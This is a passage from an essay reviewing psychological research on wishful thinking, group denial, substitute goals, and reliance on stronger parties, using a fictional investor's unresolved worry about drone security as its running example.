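Higher pay seemed to help where people could use the extra effort to get better evidence. People can't look harder at a pattern that has already disappeared, but in the fourth experiment they had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, the larger bonus reduced wishful thinking. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time, against 73% for those who never did, and showed hardly any gap. But people chose whether to count, and among all participants the bonus did not significantly reduce the gap. The result fits the findings about unclear patterns well, but it is fairly weak evidence on its own.

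Engelmann and colleagues then proposed a different model, in which people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence. On this account, Amber would not become more realistic just because a mistake about the drones would do her more harm. She would need evidence that is hard to interpret in more than one way, such as the result of paying strangers to rob a test drone. Topaz's friendly words leave her plenty of room for self-deception. However, applying the model to Amber extrapolates far from experiments with striped patches. Her belief would form over months, and she could do something about the danger, while the participants could only wait for the shock. The researchers suggest that future experiments vary, among other things, whether people can prevent the harm.

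### Not wanting to know

If clear evidence limits wishful thinking, people can protect a hope by keeping their evidence vague. The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, reviews signs that many people do this. Significant numbers refuse tests for HIV or for a genetic risk of cancer, even when the test is anonymous and their country has universal health insurance and strict laws against discrimination, so fear of practical consequences can't be the whole reason. Investors check their portfolios more often on days when the market has risen than on days when it has fallen.

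In two experiments, people received several rounds of accurate information about how their intelligence compared with other people's. One of the experiments also did this for looks. People adjusted their opinion of themselves less after bad news than after good, and some then paid not to learn their exact score. Neither happened when the researchers assigned ranks at random, presumably because people don't mind a low rank that means nothing.

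People can avoid information without holding a false belief. A man who declines a genetic test may know the odds and prefer to live with them. In Amber's case, avoidance would be dangerous even without a false belief, because she might have learned what to fix from the file in her drawer.

### How denial can spread

Irving Janis, a psychologist who studied disastrous decisions such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, used the name groupthink for a set of symptoms that included shared rationalisation and pressure on dissenters. Bénabou asks whether a group could deceive itself without such pressure, even when everyone sees the same facts. His answer depends on whether other people's denial harms you. Suppose bad news arrives about a project, and your colleagues ignore it and carry on. If their persistence does harm, your future is worse than the news alone would have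 made it, so the truth is more painful to face and you have more reason to deny it. Bénabou calls this Mutually Assured Delusion. If their persistence does some good, as when a losing team keeps trying, the news is easier to bear and you have less reason to deny it.

In his model each member of a group decides whether to work on a joint project, at a cost c. A member's payoff is

θ × [α × his own effort + (1 − α) × the average effort of the others].

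Here α is the weight of his own effort in his payoff. The value of effort, θ, is θH after good news and θL after bad news, and q is now the chance that the news is good. Someone who gets bad news can accept it and stop working, or deny it and carry on. Denial puts a small mental strain, m, on him. He feels hope or dread with strength s while he waits for the outcome, and he gives later payoffs weight δ.

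In this example, θH = 1, θL = −1, q = 0.8, α = 0.4, c = 0.1 and δ = 1, and m is close to zero. The news is bad, so any work now does damage.

Suppose first that everyone else faces the facts. They stop working and do no harm, so a person who also faces the facts gets 0. If he denies the news, he loses 0.5, made up of 0.1 from effort and 0.4 from his own mistake, but he enjoys looking forward to a project worth 1, and that pleasure is worth s to him. He is better off denying the news only if s is above 0.5.

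Suppose that everyone else is in denial. He will lose 0.6 from their work whatever he does. If he faces the facts, he also dreads that loss, which takes away a further 0.6s. If he denies them, he again loses 0.5, but hope replaces the dread. The hope is weaker than before. As a habitual denier, he knows that he would remember the news as good in any case, so he gives the project only its original 80% chance and looks forward to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Going from a dread of 0.6s to a hope of 0.6s is a gain of 1.2s, which exceeds the loss of 0.5 when s is above about 0.42.

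For values of s between about 0.42 and 0.50, the same people with the same news can settle on realism or on denial. At s = 0.45, each person gets 0 if everyone faces the facts and −0.83 if everyone denies them, including the comfort of denial. Someone who faced the facts while the others denied them would get −0.87, so nobody gains by doing it alone. In general, both outcomes are possible only if the damage members do one another, (1 − α)(−θL), is greater than the hope they lose by distrusting their own good news, (1 − q)(θH − θL). In the example, the damage is 0.6 and the lost hope is 0.4.

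Someone whose payoff depends only on himself has α = 1. In denial, he would bear the full loss from his own mistake plus the effort, 1.1 in all, so he stays realistic until s reaches 1.1. With α = 0.4, a person bears less of the harm he does, which lowers the threshold to 0.50 even if all his colleagues are realists. If they are in denial, contagion lowers it only a little further, to 0.42.

Worse news can reduce denial. If θL is −1.5, a person's own mistake harms him more, and the two thresholds rise to 0.50 and 0.70, so a group in denial at s = 0.45 would become realistic. Bénabou finds that in groups whose members depend on one another more closely, worse news can instead frighten realists into denial.

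Denial also spoils good news, because habitual deniers would have told themselves the news was good in any case and so can't be sure that it is. Across good and bad news together, the habit leaves each member of the example group about 0.31 worse off on average at s = 0.45. Even so, once a group is in denial and has put money into a project, a member who brings up the bad news may only take away everyone's hope, and the others will refuse to listen. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. He concludes that an organisation should protect whistle-blowers and appoint devil's advocates in advance, while it can still see why it needs them.

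### Why subordinates follow a leader into denial

People in an organisation do not all have the same power to hurt one another. Workers may lose their jobs if a manager bets the company on a bad product, but the manager loses little if they try too hard on it. Each person's willingness to face bad news depends most on how the people who can hurt him deal with it, so managers influence workers more than the reverse.

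The example shows this if a single manager replaces "everyone else". Her persistence would cost a worker 0.6, and his own would cost him 0.5, as before. If his s is 0.45, he faces the facts when she does and denies them when she does. If nothing he does affects her, her choice depends only on her own feelings and costs, and she may be much more or much less prone to denial than he is. Bénabou proves a more general version, in which the workers have some effect on the manager, but only when she is wavering between realism and denial.

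This worker has seen the same bad news as the manager, and in private he would still say that the project was sound. He isn't obeying her, flattering her or assuming that she knows more than he does. People also follow leaders for those reasons, so widespread optimism in a company doesn't prove that denial has spread from the top. Bénabou suggests looking at what employees do with their own money. Employees who were only pretending to believe in their company would sell its shares. But at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held on average 58% of their pension savings in company shares, and most never sold, though they could have at nearly any point.

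### What the model assumes and how well it has fared

Bénabou gives everyone the same information and makes each person's payoff a simple sum of the effects of their own effort and other people's. He does this to rule out people copying a better-informed colleague or working only because others do. He makes a stronger assumption that people can push bad news out of mind while knowing they have a habit of doing so. Denial comes more easily if they are naive about the habit. He also assumes that members of the group can't escape the consequences of what the others do. An investor who can sell her shares tomorrow has less reason to ignore bad news than one whose savings and reputation are tied up in the company.

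Some readers will doubt that people can edit their own memories, so Bénabou also builds a version of the model in which nobody distorts anything. People in it dislike learning the outcome early, and they can choose not to look. If colleagues who haven't looked make mistakes that deepen the losses in a bad outcome, the gap between good and bad outcomes widens, and learning which is coming becomes more frightening. Someone who would have looked if he were on his own may then choose not to, so wilful ignorance can spread through a group just as denial does.

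His evidence for shared denial is indirect. He wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries, including the one into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. His best statistical evidence comes from the American housing bubble that burst before the 2008 financial crisis. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell, so they evidently believed in the boom. But the figures can't show that they ignored the truth because their colleagues' mistakes had made it more painful. The business may have attracted optimists in the first place, or the managers may have picked up their optimism from one another without any such denial.

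The shock and loss experiments raise a difficulty for Bénabou's model, though Engelmann and colleagues don't discuss it in these terms. Bénabou cited Mayraz's forecasting study, among others, as evidence that people distort their beliefs more when they have more to gain from it, but that study later failed to replicate. In his model, denial spreads only because a worse prospect gives people more to escape from. Yet when Engelmann and colleagues made the possible loss fifty times larger, wishful thinking hardly increased. Their estimate is imprecise enough that a moderate effect is still possible, and losing a few pounds is much less serious than losing a career. Still, if people deceive themselves about as much over a small threat as over a large one, a colleague's denial should have little effect on their own.

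An experiment on groups could test Bénabou's explanation of how denial spreads. Researchers would give every member the same bad news and vary only whether the others' persistence hurts or helps that member. If Bénabou is right, people surrounded by deniers should deny more when the others' persistence hurts them and less when it helps them. If they behave the same in both cases, something other than his mechanism is making denial spread.

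## How a substitute can quiet a concern

Wishful thinking and denial are about what people believe. In Coral's speech, Amber also stops trying to get the drones secured after she gets something else she wanted, a friendly Topaz. In Berlin in the 1920s, the psychologist Kurt Lewin developed a theory of why people keep pursuing a goal and what makes them stop. His students tested whether doing one thing can take the place of finishing another.

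### Lewin's theory of tension

Lewin (1951), in *Field Theory in Social Science*, reduces the theory to a few assumptions. When someone intends to reach a goal, a tension t builds up in the part of him that corresponds to that goal. When he reaches the goal, t drops to zero. As long as t is above zero, a force pushes him towards the goal and makes him think about it.

Lewin (1928) argued in *Die Entwicklung der experimentellen Willenspsychologie und die Psychotherapie*, a lecture to psychotherapists, that tensions, not pleasure and displeasure, were the basic causes of what people did in his group's experiments. He did not use "tension" to mean a feeling, and he added that intentions that felt very strong when people formed them often had little effect later.

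Bluma Zeigarnik, one of his students, tested the assumption about thinking. She gave people about twenty small tasks, interrupted half of them, and later asked which tasks they remembered. People recalled about 1.9 unfinished tasks for every finished one.

In Lewin's theory, the tension ends when the person considers the goal reached, even if an onlooker would disagree. The psychologist Alfred Marrow told people that he only wanted to know whether they could do each task, and that he would interrupt them as soon as he thought they could. An interruption now meant success, and the ratio was 0.74. Zeigarnik found a ratio of 1.1 for tasks without a natural end, such as threading beads, and 1.8 for tasks with one, such as modelling a chair. Lewin thought people threading beads feel finished wherever they stop. Securing a system is more like threading beads, because nobody can be sure of having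 found the last flaw. If Lewin was right, Amber could feel finished at almost any point.

### Going back to an interrupted task

Another student, Maria Ovsiankina, tested the push to act by interrupting people in the middle of a task and watching whether they went back to it. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025), which combines the results of such experiments from the 1920s onwards, reports that her 28 participants resumed the task, or showed signs of wanting to, 91% of the time. In his lecture, Lewin said that people went back even after half an hour, after someone had lured them into another room, or when they knew the experimenter didn't want them to. They also went back to tasks they disliked, and then felt as if they were acting under a compulsion. How absorbed they had been in the task mattered a good deal.

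When the experimenter pressed people not to resume, some resumed secretly and others turned to what Lewin called substitute satisfaction. His example comes from a film of a boy, not quite three, who wants to stroke a small dog but is afraid of it. An older girl catches the dog. The boy reaches out over its head, pulls his hand back, steps behind the girl and strokes her head instead.

The boy did one thing in place of another, but we can't tell from the film whether he wanted to stroke the dog any less afterwards. To find that out, an experimenter has to interrupt a task, supply a substitute and see whether people still return to the original. Lissner and Henle, who studied such substitutes in the 1930s and 1940s, found that people returned less often the more the new task resembled the old one. A pleasant distraction is evidently not enough, since the 155 children and adults Wera Mahler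 (1933) studied still resumed the original task 78% of the time on average when she offered them interesting alternatives.

Mahler's paper was about substitute actions with different "degrees of reality", and an audience could make a substitute more real. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, explain this with a student who sets out to solve some addition problems. He may come to see his aim as showing that he is good at mathematics, which subtraction problems would serve just as well. Ovsiankina and Mahler observed that a substitute gave people the sense of having reached the broader goal if someone else had witnessed it. Amber's aim could broaden in the same way, from drones that no stranger can cheat to having done something about drone security. A conversation in which Topaz agrees with her would serve that broader aim, with Topaz as the witness.

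### What survived later experiments

Ghibellini and Meier examined 59 publications and did not confirm Zeigarnik's finding that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. Across 38 of them, people recalled 0.99 unfinished tasks for every finished one. Zeigarnik's figure was high partly because she calculated a ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios. Suppose one person recalls eight unfinished tasks and four finished ones, and another recalls four unfinished and eight finished. Their ratios, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, although together they recalled twelve tasks of each kind. Dividing the average number of unfinished tasks recalled by the average number of finished ones lowers Zeigarnik's own ratio from 1.9 to 1.6.

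The evidence for the tendency to resume is stronger. Across 21 publications, people went back to interrupted tasks 67% of the time. In the largest study, 875 people playing an online game saw a message about an invented network problem, with an instruction to wait for a minute. About 74% dismissed the message and kept playing.

Ghibellini and Meier call 67% well above a chance rate of 50%, but we have no reason to expect 50% from people who feel no push to finish. Someone left alone with a half-finished puzzle may pick it up out of boredom, and someone playing a game may like playing. Ghibellini and Meier acknowledge that a proper baseline is hard to calculate, because some experimenters left people alone and watched while others gave them new tasks and measured how strongly they resisted. They treat the 67% as a rough indication.

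Lewin had derived both effects from the same tension. Unfinished goals don't stay in people's memories as a general rule, as he claimed they would, but people do tend to go back to them. Many psychologists now explain this tendency without tension. They think an intention remains slightly active in the mind until there is an opportunity to act. The drone story depends only on the tendency to go back to unfinished goals, because Amber remembers that the drones are unsecured but stops doing anything about it.

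The evidence about substitutes is weaker. Ghibellini and Meier combined the rates at which people resumed tasks, but did not estimate how much a good substitute lowers those rates, so this part of the theory still depends on a few old experiments. Marrow's experiment and the one with beads both measured recall, so they are doubtful evidence that feeling finished is what matters.

### When other people notice an intention

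Gollwitzer and colleagues expected that telling others about an intention would make people less likely to act on it if it served an identity goal, which is a goal of becoming a certain kind of person, such as a lawyer or a good parent. If others notice what an aspiring lawyer intends to do, he may already feel more like a lawyer and have less need to do it. People commonly assume that telling others makes them more likely to act, because they will want to be consistent and will feel accountable. The researchers tested their prediction in four experiments with 168 students in Germany.

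In the first experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down their two most important study plans for the coming week. The experimenter either read the plans or said the page was there by mistake and she would throw it away. A week later, the students whose plans she had ignored reported acting on each plan on an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for those whose plans she had read.

Students may report their own studying inaccurately, so in the second experiment the researchers timed it. They used 30 law students who were highly committed to their profession and had said they intended to make the best possible use of opportunities to learn law. The experimenter looked at and asked about this stated intention with some students but not others. Each student could then work on criminal cases for as long as they liked up to 45 minutes, and could finish any case they were on when the time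 ran out. Students whose intention the experimenter had acknowledged worked for 41.5 minutes on average, and the others for 45.7.

The third experiment tested whether the effect depends on commitment. The researchers analysed data from 57 psychology students who intended to watch videotapes of therapy sessions. They gave each student a 40-minute tape of a session, which the student could switch off at any time. The strongly committed students wanted to become clinical psychologists and would have changed universities for better training. They watched for 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their intention and 39 minutes if not. Less committed would-be clinicians watched for about 31 minutes either way, and being noticed made no difference to students who wanted to go into other fields.

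An 11-minute gap is large, but the strongly committed group had only about a dozen students. Among all the would-be clinicians, the gap was under five minutes and was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in the predicted direction alone.

In the last experiment, 24 law students wrote down what they intended to do for their careers. Half then told the experimenter and two supposed fellow students about it, while the other half rated pictures of landscapes. Afterwards, everyone marked a line to show how much they felt like a jurist at that moment. Those who had told others averaged 4.2, compared with 3.1 for the rest. Gollwitzer and colleagues conclude that recognition gives people a premature sense of already being what they want to become. However, only the group that told others had just been talking about legal careers, so the topic alone might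 explain the difference.

Mirjam Glessmer, an academic who blogs about oceanography and teaching, reviewed some of the later research on the theory in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?* and concluded that there was no clear answer yet. She reports that Lalot and colleagues (2019) found that people who saw themselves as green generally had stronger intentions to act green. This link disappeared among people who had already done a lot for the environment and whose values had majority support. She also reports that Sciara and colleagues (2023) found that medical and law students with strong but unfulfilled career goals posted many symbols of their future profession on Instagram. Both results fit the theory, but neither study repeated the original test of whether people do less after others notice their intention.

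If the effect is real, it may apply to Topaz more directly than to Amber. He has told the investors how concerned he is about the ethics of drone safety. If he badly wants to be a responsible founder, he may feel that he already is one when the investors nod, and so feel less need to do the work of becoming one.

Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest some possible remedies, though they did not test them. Someone could state an intention with definite standards, so that the audience can check whether he has carried it out, or add a plan for when and where he will act.

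### Plans that stop intrusive thoughts

A plan can also quiet a concern before anyone has acted on it. Masicampo and Baumeister (2011), in *Consider it done!*, reminded people of goals they had not yet fulfilled. People then had intrusive thoughts about the goals while reading something unrelated, thought of words connected with the goals more easily, and did worse at solving anagrams. Letting people make specific plans for their goals eliminated these effects, even though the goals were still unfulfilled.

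This supports Coral's speech less than it first seems to. A plan secures nothing on the day someone makes it, but in the experiment that tested whether people followed through, those who had no more intrusive thoughts were also the ones who later carried out their plans. Masicampo and Baumeister think that a plan suspends the drive to reach a goal until the time the plan specifies. A person who relaxes in this way has not made the error in the drone story, because she will take up the work again. If Amber decided to ask Topaz on the first of March for his test results, and to hire her own testers if he had none, she could reasonably think about something else in February.

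"Topaz will take care of it" has no such date in it and, unlike the plans in the experiments, depends on someone else to carry it out. People may have some sense of whether they mean to keep a promise to themselves, which could be why only sincere plans cleared their minds. Amber can't sense Topaz's intentions that way, so a plan he never meant to follow could still clear her mind.

Masicampo and Baumeister also found that people's emotions did not have to change for a plan to work. This agrees with Lewin, who thought that tension mattered and pleasant and unpleasant feelings were secondary. The finding is a problem for Coral's explanation, and for the definition of the error, in which a feeling of relief stops Amber's efforts. She might instead stop because the matter seems settled, and any relief might accompany that without causing her to stop.

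### One protective step and then no more

The idea closest to Coral's explanation is single-action bias, a tendency to take one step against a threat and then neglect others that would still help. Climate Crisis Psychology's *Correlates of Collective Behavioral Engagement* traces it to research by Weber in 1997. On this account, people take the first step partly to relieve their worry, and this often works even if the step does little to reduce the threat. Someone frightened by climate change might buy a reusable cup, feel better and never write to a politician.

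Some experimental evidence suggests this happens. Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) reports research by Vlasceanu and colleagues on the effects of different climate messages. Material that dealt only with personal behaviour made people less likely to commit to collective action, such as voting or joining a demonstration. That could be a poor exchange, since one estimate suggests a single vote in a Canadian national election could do more than twenty times as much good as skipping a long flight.

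But the people in this research had received a message about personal behaviour, and they may not have taken any step that could calm them. The message may have changed their beliefs about what works by leading them to conclude that climate change was mainly a matter of personal habits. It could have done so without relieving their worry.

Following the same people over several years gives a better idea of what happens after they act. Ghasemi and colleagues did this with almost 2,800 Australians who answered an annual survey at least twice between 2021 and 2024. The survey covered private action (recycling, diet and cycling to work), collective action (petitions and demonstrations) and support for climate policies. As Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) reports, people who did more privately also did more collectively and were more supportive of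 policies. But when someone's private efforts increased in one year, that person became neither more nor less likely to take collective action or support climate policies the next year. The researchers found no gradual effect over several years either.

These results count against both a strong, lasting single-action bias and the rival idea that small steps lead people to larger ones. Ghasemi and colleagues think that private and public efforts both express values people already have, which resembles one of Sandman's explanations for why people who get flu shots also take other precautions. A yearly survey could still miss relief that lasts a week, and people can miss a decision in that time. Most people who recycle also remain aware that climate change is going on, whereas Amber might think Topaz's word settles the matter. Anthropocene adds a similar condition to its reassuring conclusion,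 that nobody should present small efforts as the whole solution.

### From a puzzle to a fleet of drones

Someone who wanted to explain Amber's behaviour with these findings would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Amber's concern about the drones works like an interrupted task and keeps pushing her to go back to it.
2. Something short of secure drones can end this push if it seems to her to serve the same purpose.
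3. Topaz's agreement seems to her to serve that purpose, especially as he witnesses her effort.
4. So when he agrees, she stops pressing him, though nobody has made the drones any harder to rob.

The second premise has moderate support. Doing a similar task could substitute for an interrupted one, and making a plan could stop intrusive thoughts, though this held mostly for people who went on to act.

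The third depends on what Topaz's agreement means to Amber. In Coral's speech, winning an ally is enough to quiet her wish for secure drones. The theory behind the identity experiments is stricter. According to Gollwitzer and colleagues, a general boost to self-esteem does not make up for a missing part of an identity, and only something that stands for that particular identity can. Lissner and Henle's finding about similar tasks suggests the same. Amber's pleasure at winning over an important man should therefore not quiet her concern about theft, unless she also takes his friendliness as progress on security. She easily could, because she has spent the whole dialogue trying to get him to listen.

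The first premise is the weakest, because it extends findings about small personal goals to a danger that other people control. Ovsiankina's participants could finish their tasks themselves, and nobody suffered if they didn't. Gollwitzer's students could choose whether to study. Amber can't rewrite the drones' software, and if thieves empty the drones, her company's customers will lose money whether or not she considers the matter closed. None of these experiments tested whether concern about a serious threat to other people persists when concern about a half-finished puzzle would not.

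Ghibellini and Meier describe experiments by Liberman and colleagues (1999), who interrupted people during a task and let them either return to it or take up a substitute. In one version people earned points for finishing, and in another they lost points for failing to finish. Those who stood to lose points were more inclined to return to the original task. Amber is trying to prevent a loss, so she may be harder to satisfy with a substitute than someone hoping for a gain. But Ovsiankina's participants turned to substitutes when the experimenter discouraged them from resuming, and Amber is in a similar position whenever Topaz resists.

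Amber's dependence on Topaz also makes her behaviour harder to interpret. Stroking a girl's head brings nobody closer to stroking a dog, but the drones can't be secured without Topaz's agreement. His agreement could be an empty substitute or the first real step, and either way Amber might reasonably press him less while she waits to see what he does. An experimenter who saw only that people relaxed after such an agreement could not tell whether they had made Amber's mistake. The experimenter would also have to give them an easy way to check on the promise and see whether they used it.

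## The wish for a stronger party to take over

In Coral's speech, Amber can be happy without believing that anyone has secured the drones yet, as long as she believes someone more powerful will. She might believe this because she thinks Topaz is the right person to do it (what psychologists call proxy control), because having him on her side makes her feel stronger (vicarious control), or because she feels so powerless that she needs to think somebody is in charge (compensatory control). The evidence for these three differs a good deal.

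### Proxy, vicarious and compensatory control

Proxy control, which the psychologist Albert Bandura also calls proxy agency, means getting an outcome by having someone with more power or skill act for you. *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (Bandura, 2018) describes how people who have no direct control over the conditions they live in influence others who have the resources, knowledge and means to act for them. For example, a tenant who can't mend a street light gets her councillor to have it mended. People also hand over things they could learn to do themselves, because learning takes long hours and being in charge brings stress and risk. Relying on others in this way can harm people, and Bandura writes in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (1982) that their beliefs about their own abilities help explain the "self-debilitating effects of proxy control".

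A tenant who relies on a councillor to get a streetlight fixed has controlled nothing if he forgets, however much she likes him. Vicarious control doesn't depend on results. *Changing the World and Changing the Self* (Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder, 1982) distinguishes primary control, changing the world to suit oneself, from secondary control, changing oneself to fit the world. Vicarious control is a kind of secondary control in which people align themselves with someone powerful, or submit to them, and feel that they share in the power. The paper's examples include a child who boasts that his daddy is stronger than yours, and the millions of Americans who felt a rush of pride when their hockey team won the 1980 Olympics.

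Rothbaum and colleagues argue that people want to associate with the powerful for its own sake, whereas Bandura suggested that people imitate the powerful to get things. They cite a study in which children copied the picture preferences of their more dominant parent even when it was clear that the parents would never know, so the copying could not win favour. But they admit that the experimental evidence for vicarious control is mostly indirect, and that researchers still needed to ask people whether they felt more in control. They also expect people to turn to secondary control after failing to change the world, though they call the evidence for that order far from clear-cut. Amber would fit the pattern, since Coral has already rejected every remedy she proposed.

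Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008), in *God and the government*, proposed that people whose own control is low or under threat believe more strongly in an outside authority that keeps the world in order, such as God or the state. This compensatory control requires no relationship with the authority. In three experiments, people who felt less in control held this belief more strongly or defended their political system more. In a fourth, people who read a challenge to the usefulness of such authorities then overestimated their own control. In data from 67 countries, people with less personal control favoured government control more.

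Amber exercises proxy control if Topaz rebuilds the software because she asked him to. She has vicarious control if his friendship makes her feel powerful while he does nothing. She has compensatory control if, after failing to influence anything, she comes to think more highly of Topaz or of the agency that licenses drones. All three could relieve her unease, but only proxy control makes the drones harder to rob.

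### Belief in God after a loss of control

In the best-known experiment by Kay and colleagues, one group recalled a good event from recent months that they had controlled completely, and another recalled one they had not controlled at all. The events were pleasant so that bad memories couldn't explain the result. The second group then found it more believable that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controlled events in the universe. The difference disappeared when the questions described God as a creator instead of a controller.

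Kay's later experiments suggested that one authority can stand in for another. Pacific Standard's *The Psychological Seesaw of God and Country* reports that 48 Canadians read an invented news article about whether their government was likely to fall. Those who read that an election could come at any time believed more strongly in a controlling God. Malaysian students showed the same pattern around their country's 2008 election. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* describes another experiment in which an unstable government did not affect belief in God as a source of meaning, so people seemed to be looking specifically for control.

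The first experiment had only nine people in each group. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2018), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated it with 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States, and fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. On a seven-point scale of belief in a controlling God, Dutch people who recalled an uncontrolled event averaged 2.55 and the others averaged 2.76, the opposite of the prediction. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20. The Dutch data were about five times more probable if the memory task had no effect than if it had the predicted effect, and the American data were about eleven times more probable.

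The memory task also failed to make people feel less in control of their lives. Participants followed the instructions and rated the uncontrolled events as far less controllable than the controlled ones, but the events were often trivial. One American wrote that a neighbour had quietly paid for dinner. The replication therefore doesn't show what people believe after a serious loss of control, but it removes most of the support the first experiment gave the theory, because that experiment used the same task.

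Hoogeveen and colleagues also compared people who generally felt more or less in control, regardless of which event they had recalled. Americans who felt less in control believed somewhat more in a controlling God, but the Dutch showed no such link. The American result is hard to interpret, because believing that God controls the world may itself lead people to feel less in control.

Researchers have pooled many experiments on related effects, such as whether people who feel less in control see patterns that aren't there. Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015), in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, combined 55 studies and found a moderate correlation of 0.25. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, redid the analysis and found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing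 results had been less likely to be published. When they corrected for it, the correlation fell to about 0.19, so the threat to control accounted for under 4% of the variation between people. They also ran seven experiments and found no effect in any of them. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, pooled published and unpublished studies of belief in conspiracy theories and found an overall effect close to zero.

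Some people who feel powerless turn against the authorities. *Political change as group-based control* reports five experiments in the context of an economic or political crisis. In four of them, a threat to personal control made people less likely to support the traditional parties. The exception was in Spain, after two elections in six months had failed to produce a working government. Perhaps people defend an established power mainly when they see no way to replace it. *To change, but not to preserve!* (2024) similarly found that people whose control was threatened conformed more to their group's norms if the norms favoured change, but not if they favoured the status quo.

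A related idea is that people take more risks when they feel protected by a higher power. In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported nine studies in which reminders of God increased risk-taking. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two replications, with 1,104 people in total, and neither found the effect.

The remaining evidence is a small average effect across many kinds of experiment, and correlations that have other possible explanations. It is still plausible that people who lose control of something important for months, rather than for the length of a memory task, look for an authority to believe in. But the experiments give little reason to assume that Amber would.

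### Trusting whoever seems to understand

Amber lacks knowledge as well as power, because she can't judge the drones' software herself. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, argue that people who can't understand a public issue feel dependent on the government to deal with it. Doubting something they depend on is uncomfortable, so they trust the government more. They then avoid learning about the issue, because what they learn might spoil that trust.

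In four of their five studies, people read either a simple or a complicated description of the same subject and then answered questions. Three of these studies measured trust in the government. In two of those, Canadian undergraduates read about sources of energy. In the third, members of the Canadian public read about the economy, which was then in poor shape after the 2008 recession.

| Subject | People | Measure | Average after the simple text | Average after the complicated text |
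|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of fusion power | 48 | Trust in government (1–9) | 5.39 | 6.31 |
| A biofuel | 46 | Dependence on government (1–9) | 4.28 | 5.13 |
| | | Trust in government (1–9) | 4.53 | 5.37 |
| The economy | 58 | Dependence on government (1–9) | 3.64 | 4.83 |
| | | Trust in government (1–9) | 3.66 | 4.94 |
| | | Wish to avoid the subject (1–7) | 2.40 | 3.12 |

In the biofuel study, people who had read the complicated text were also more willing to let politicians, rather than scientists, have the final say on energy. In the study of the economy, people ticked which of 18 steps, such as growing vegetables or walking dogs for money, they could take to get through the recession. Those who had read the simple text ticked 7.2 on average and the others 5.1, although the difficulty of the text did not affect their ability to take these steps.

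The other two studies looked more closely at avoidance. In one, 163 Americans said how complicated they found the management of energy resources, then read that their country had either 40 or 240 years of oil left. Those who read 40 years would have had more reason to learn about the subject, but in that group, people who found it complicated were more inclined to say they would rather not know how bad things were. Among those who read 240 years, the link was weak enough to be chance. On average, the two groups did not clearly differ in how much they wanted to avoid the issue.

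In the other study, 197 Americans read a simple or complicated account of the economy and then rated headlines, believing that their ratings would help decide which article they had to read. Among the people the recession had hit hardest, those who had read the complicated account were more likely to avoid the gloomy and vague headlines, but not the cheerful ones. This is some evidence that the avoidance was motivated, because people who merely expected not to understand the articles would have avoided all three kinds. Among the people least affected, however, the complicated account made the gloomy articles more attractive.

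These studies were small, and several results only just reached statistical significance. If the true difference in trust were the same size as the one found in the fusion study, an experiment of that size would detect it only about half the time. The researchers changed only the text, then measured dependence, trust and avoidance one after another, so they can't be sure that each caused the next. In an earlier experiment that they cite, people led to feel more dependent on their university became more supportive of its funding decisions, which gives some support for one of these links.

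Part of what they found may also be sensible. Someone who has just discovered that he can't understand fusion may reasonably prefer to leave it to agencies that employ scientists. The wish not to hear bad news is harder to defend, because a person who has handed over a problem needs to know if it is going badly.

If Shepherd and Kay are right, a warning can have the opposite of its intended effect. Their first example is the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, in which Al Gore rides a lift almost to the ceiling to show how far carbon dioxide levels will rise. They suspect that viewers who conclude the problem is enormously complicated may leave it to the government. Coral spends two long conversations explaining that security takes a rare skill Amber lacks. Amber might conclude that she must check on Topaz more carefully, or that she had better trust him. The Association for Psychological Science's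 *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* reports that Kay and his colleague Justin Friesen list four conditions that lead people to defend a system: a threat to it, dependence on it, being unable to leave it, and low personal control. An investor whose money is locked into a troubled company could meet all four.

### Leaving it to everybody and leaving it to Topaz

People can also fail to act because each assumes that somebody else will, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment published in 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, then played a recording that made it seem as if another participant was having a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and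 31% of those who believed there were four others.

Each student was much less likely to help in a larger group, but the victim was hardly worse off. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is about 84%. Amber's customers don't have that protection. If she and the other investors all rely on Topaz and he does nothing, nobody will secure the drones.

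Many of the students who failed to report the seizure had trembling hands, and they asked whether the victim was all right. They felt less responsible but were still uneasy, whereas Amber's unease goes away because she has put her trust in one particular man.

In *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication*, Bandura distinguishes displacement of responsibility from diffusion of responsibility. People displace responsibility when they do harm on the orders of an authority who accepts the blame, and so feel that the act is not really theirs. A programmer who ships insecure drones because Topaz told him to might feel this. Amber has no such orders and isn't shipping the drones. She took on a worry of her own accord and is now giving it to someone else.

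The usual remedy for diffusion of responsibility is to assign it to one named person, so that nobody can assume somebody else will act. That would stop the investors from waiting for one another. But if the person they name has no power or no idea what to do, like the Special Advisor on Robustness whom Amber proposes, they have replaced one reason for doing nothing with another.

### When it is reasonable to hand a problem over

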